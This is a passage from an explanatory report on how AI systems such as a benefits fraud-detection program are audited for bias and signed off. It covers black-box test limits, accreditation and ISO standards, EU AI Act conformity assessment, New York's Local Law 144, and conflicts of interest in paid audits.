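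Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, varying the data that the auditor received. One model predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted who in New York had public health insurance. Confusion matrices stayed reliable with more than 5,000 people, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. Individual records were less reliable, and when the auditor got 70% fewer of them, only 68% of the estimates fell within the range that the full data gave. Querying the model could give misleading results if one important input was missing.

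Auditors who have none of the model's answers can try to build a copy of it from similar records. On the parole data, they would have needed about 160% more records to get reasonably reliable results. The simulated auditors also knew the type of model and its training settings, which a secretive supplier would not disclose.

These results suggest that a laboratory negotiating with a supplier over bias should usually ask for more cases and every input the system uses before asking for the weights. Deeper access is more useful when the laboratory has to explain a disparity or suspects that the supplier is altering answers.

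### What a black-box report may claim

The left column below lists statements that a black-box test of the fraud program could support, given the right results. The right column lists conclusions that such a test could not support.

| The report may say | It may not say |
|---|---|
| In claims from the stated period, this version at a threshold of 50 had a gap in false positive rates of 3.0 ± 3.7 points | The program is unbiased |
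| Changing only the claimant's name did not change the answer in any of the pairs tested | The program uses neither ethnicity nor a stand-in for it |
| The program made no errors in 500 cases from different people, so its error rate is probably below 0.6% | The program cannot fail |
| The program wrongly flags more honest claims from one district | The supplier intended this, or biased training data caused it |
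| The program was 85% accurate on claims made after its training ended | Caseworkers who use the program will be right 85% of the time |

Casper and colleagues recommend that testers disclose their access and methods in every audit. If the fraud program ran on the supplier's server and returned only "flag" or "no flag", the tester should state this next to the result so that the agency knows the supplier could have altered the answers.

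## Who may sign off, and what do the rules require?

Almost anyone can offer to audit an AI system, so an agency that wants an outside test of its fraud-detection program has to vet the tester before relying on the results. It also has to know what kind of document it is getting, because suppliers can show buyers several kinds that look alike.

### Who vouches for the tester?

An accreditation body such as UKAS examines a laboratory's staff, methods and records, then accredits it for a stated list of tasks. A laboratory accredited to test steel has not shown that it can test software, so the agency should read the list.

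Different bodies answer to different written standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a document on assessing AI systems, names the main ones.

| Body | What it vouches for | Standard it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | A measured result, such as a false positive rate | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certifier | That a product meets a stated requirement | ISO/IEC 17065 |
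| Management-system certifier | That an organisation follows stated procedures | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Validation or verification body | That somebody else's claim holds up | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Accreditation body | That the others are competent | ISO/IEC 17011 |

National metrology institutes such as NPL and PTB mostly vouch for one another by reviewing each other's work and measuring the same objects. Laboratories could do something similar for the fraud program by testing the same version on separate samples of claims. If two laboratories measured gaps of 3 and 7 percentage points, each with a standard uncertainty of 1.87 points, the difference would be 1.5 times its standard uncertainty, so the results would be compatible.

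### A certificate, an audit and a test

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, covering policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews. A certifier checks that the organisation has these and uses them. Two suppliers could both hold the certificate and sell programs with very different error rates. Zeuner and Couvreur make the same point about management guidelines in general, which they say can leave the managed systems' actual properties unclear. The certificate is still useful evidence on matters that a single test can't cover, such as whether the supplier will log changes and deal with complaints.

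An auditor can also check the supplier's own bias tests. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) describes such a check for a program from HackerRank, which sells online tests for job candidates. The program takes webcam pictures during a test to look for cheating. It flags a candidate if 90% of the pictures show no face, if any picture shows two or more faces, or if different people appear at different times.

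HackerRank ran the bias test itself in June 2024. It said it had too little data from real candidates, so it used photographs from FairFace, a public collection of faces labelled by race and gender. The share of photographs without a flag was 1.000 in every group, so every impact ratio was 1.000. BABL AI read HackerRank's documents, interviewed its employees, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data, then gave the company a pass in every section.

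BABL AI discloses that the data was limited in amount and quality, that nobody tested some characteristics, including age and disability, and that it did not certify the program as "bias-free". But it doesn't explain why HackerRank describes a sample of 100 images per category while the results table counts 2,000 for Black women alone. If the program flagged none of 2,000 photographs, its error rate for that group is probably below 0.15%, compared with below 3% if it flagged none of 100.

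The published rates also cover only the no-face check. BABL AI treats them as equivalent to rates for the whole program, and even as very cautious, because a real flag requires several flagged pictures. The no-face check does require several, but one picture with two apparent faces is enough to flag a candidate. If the program wrongly detected a second face in 0.1% of pictures and took 60 per session, it would flag about 6% of honest candidates, assuming independent errors. Single photographs of different people also can't show how often the program mistakes one candidate for two different people, which is where differences in face recognition accuracy would matter most.

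In a new test, volunteers from each group would sit in front of their own webcams for a whole session, and the tester would count the flags. An audit of the supplier's tests can find false statements and arithmetic errors, but it is limited to what the supplier chose to measure.

The certifier BSI tests algorithms and datasets and, if the results support the supplier's performance figures, issues a letter confirming them. A buyer can then trust those figures more, but still has to judge whether they are the relevant ones.

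### What the written standards specify

In November 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2), a technical specification that adapts an older series of software testing standards to AI systems. The tester lists what could go wrong with a system and chooses tests to suit those risks. Some tests examine the data, including the reference answers, and others examine the model's performance. The specification also covers how to document the tests and measure the share of relevant cases they include.

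One risk in the fraud program is that investigators misread foreign documents. To test for this, a better-qualified team would re-examine a sample of the claims that include such documents. The specification allows for this kind of error in its definition of "ground truth": according to a note, the labels need not correspond to the real-world values.

The stated scope of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 is the choice and application of test methods. Someone still has to set the acceptable limits, so the agency cannot tell whether the program is fair enough from a report that a laboratory followed the specification.

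European standards are meant to carry more legal weight. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), its system is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for the standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management within suppliers' organisations, and were still developing the standards that should specify how to test accuracy and bias. VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, describes another draft, prEN 18285, as a framework for the assessments themselves.

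### Verification before use and at intervals

METAS, the Swiss metrology institute, is developing a scheme that resembles the official checks on shop scales, which inspectors verify before use and again at intervals. Zeuner and Couvreur argue that buyers can't assume an AI application will keep the properties it had when they bought it, as they normally do with products, because its behaviour can change soon after it goes into service.

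The scheme has three tiers: the environment in which the system runs, the system's behaviour and the competence of its users. The tester examines each tier in five phases of the system's life (design, development, operation, maintenance and disposal), which makes 15 steps. At each step the tester starts from a list of properties the system should keep, such as fairness or low uncertainty, and checks what might damage them and how the supplier protects them. For the fraud program, testing behaviour during operation would include measuring the false positive rates again, and testing user competence would include checking that caseworkers know how often a flag is wrong.

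Zeuner and Couvreur would let whoever commissions the test supply a list of requirements, so that nobody has to wait for an official standard. The agency could submit its five-point limit immediately. But they would also let manufacturers interpret which properties are adequate, and a supplier could use that freedom to promise little. When they presented the scheme in September 2025, they gave no sample sizes, tolerances or intervals between checks, and reported no trials.

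### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market, but usually lets the supplier carry it out. When the law requires an outside assessor, it is normally a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the amendments and dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

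| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, public benefits, credit scoring and other listed uses outside biometrics | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face identification, where the supplier has fully applied harmonised standards | The supplier or a notified body, as the supplier prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same uses, where standards are missing or the supplier has applied only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
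| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public regulator takes the place of the notified body.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the fraud program were sold to an EU agency in 2027, its supplier could therefore have until 2030 to comply, and would then do the assessment itself.

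Outside assessment of biometrics will decline when the standards arrive, because suppliers that apply them in full can choose to assess themselves. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. An agency that doesn't want to wait can require a third-party test in its contract.

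Even an outside assessment may not include a fresh test. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the supplier's quality management and technical documents, and can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It runs its own tests only if the supplier's don't satisfy it, and gets access to the trained model's parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. This order is sensible for most questions about error rates, since a tester usually learns more from extra cases than from the weights. But a notified body that tests a system on the supplier's data may repeat the supplier's mistakes. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, accepts that its members may need independent datasets.

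Outside laboratories also face limits on access to sensitive data. The amended Act lets suppliers and users of AI systems process data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but only if no other party gets access to the data. A laboratory therefore could not borrow the agency's records under this provision. It might instead recruit volunteers who consent, or ask the agency for counts of right and wrong answers in each group.

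### New York's Local Law 144

Unlike the EU, New York City requires an outside auditor for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity.

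The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.4 complies if it publishes the figure, though it may still face a claim under discrimination law. In the criteria it wrote for this law, BABL AI asks for a justification when a ratio is below 0.8. It also lets a company leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, such as 99 people out of 5,000 applicants, if the company explains why.

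Publication is a safeguard only if employers publish. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

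The law itself creates that trouble, because inspectors have nothing to check when an employer neither mentions its software nor posts an audit. The city could look for such employers by asking software suppliers for lists of their New York customers, if it has the power.

### The UK's voluntary approach

The UK has no general law that requires a third-party test of high-risk AI. In its 2025 assurance roadmap, the government instead aims to build a market of trustworthy assessors. It favours starting with a professional certification or registration scheme for individual assessors, and promises an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Certification could help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but a well-qualified tester can still be given a poor question, too few cases or no access. A supplier that expects a bad result can also decline the test, unless a buyer insists on one.

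### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tried out a broader kind of outside assessment (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*). The assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people affected, collects data, code and documents, and grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor had too little access to judge, and sign-off reports could usefully include the same option.

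Members of the team tried the process on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large firm had already abandoned, and a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool.

The interviews revealed problems that measuring error rates would not have. The firm had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and an employee described the tool as "something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what the teams knew about their systems. Kim and colleagues conclude that, when money is short, assessment may be most valuable at the very start of a project.

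These results are about organisations; the team collected no data on how well either system performed, so the trials can't show whether a good grade goes with low error rates or small gaps between groups. The researchers were also testing their own design, and they changed it after the first trial. They interviewed six outside experts, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. Most of the experts thought the process sound overall, but all six judged it from a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came from PwC, an accounting firm that would have an interest in a market for AI assurance.

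The experts doubted that companies would volunteer for third-party assurance, and one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to it. Two wanted assessors to form a continuing partnership with the companies and help them improve. That could be good for the system, but it would create the conflict of interest that O'Neil sees when auditors also make repairs.

### Who pays, who picks the test and who publishes

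Suppliers usually pay for assessments of their own products. BABL AI states that its fee does not depend on its decision. That rules out a bonus for a pass, but an auditor that fails a client's system may still lose that client's next audit, which Local Law 144 requires every year. Under the AI Act, the supplier may pick any notified body for most systems, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another one. This stops a supplier from running several assessments at once and using the most lenient.

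Making the buyer pay doesn't fully solve the problem, because the benefits agency saves money if the program passes. A regulator could instead charge all suppliers a levy and assign the laboratories itself, though it would need legal powers to do this.

Who chooses the test may matter more than the fee. HackerRank chose the photographs, the measure and the sample for the test that BABL AI audited. NIST and PTB choose the test cases themselves, so a supplier can't steer them towards easy ones. A tester's choices also depend on its access to the model. Fryc (2025) complains in *Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* that no clear rule fixes how much of a model an auditor may examine, so companies are unlikely to offer more than they must. Fryc would give auditors black-box access plus the training data. For a sign-off test of error rates, the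 right to submit enough cases of their own choosing would help testers more than the training data would.

A supplier that controls publication can hire several laboratories and release only the best report, which has the same effect as repeating a test until the system passes. Buyers may also see only the supplier's version of the results, as Essex Police did with accuracy figures their supplier attributed to NIST. NIST avoids both problems by publishing its face recognition results itself.

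The agency can write similar terms into the contract. The laboratory would register its test plan before testing starts, receive the same fee whatever it finds, and publish the full result on a fixed date. The supplier could have two weeks to point out factual errors and trade secrets, but could not veto the verdict.
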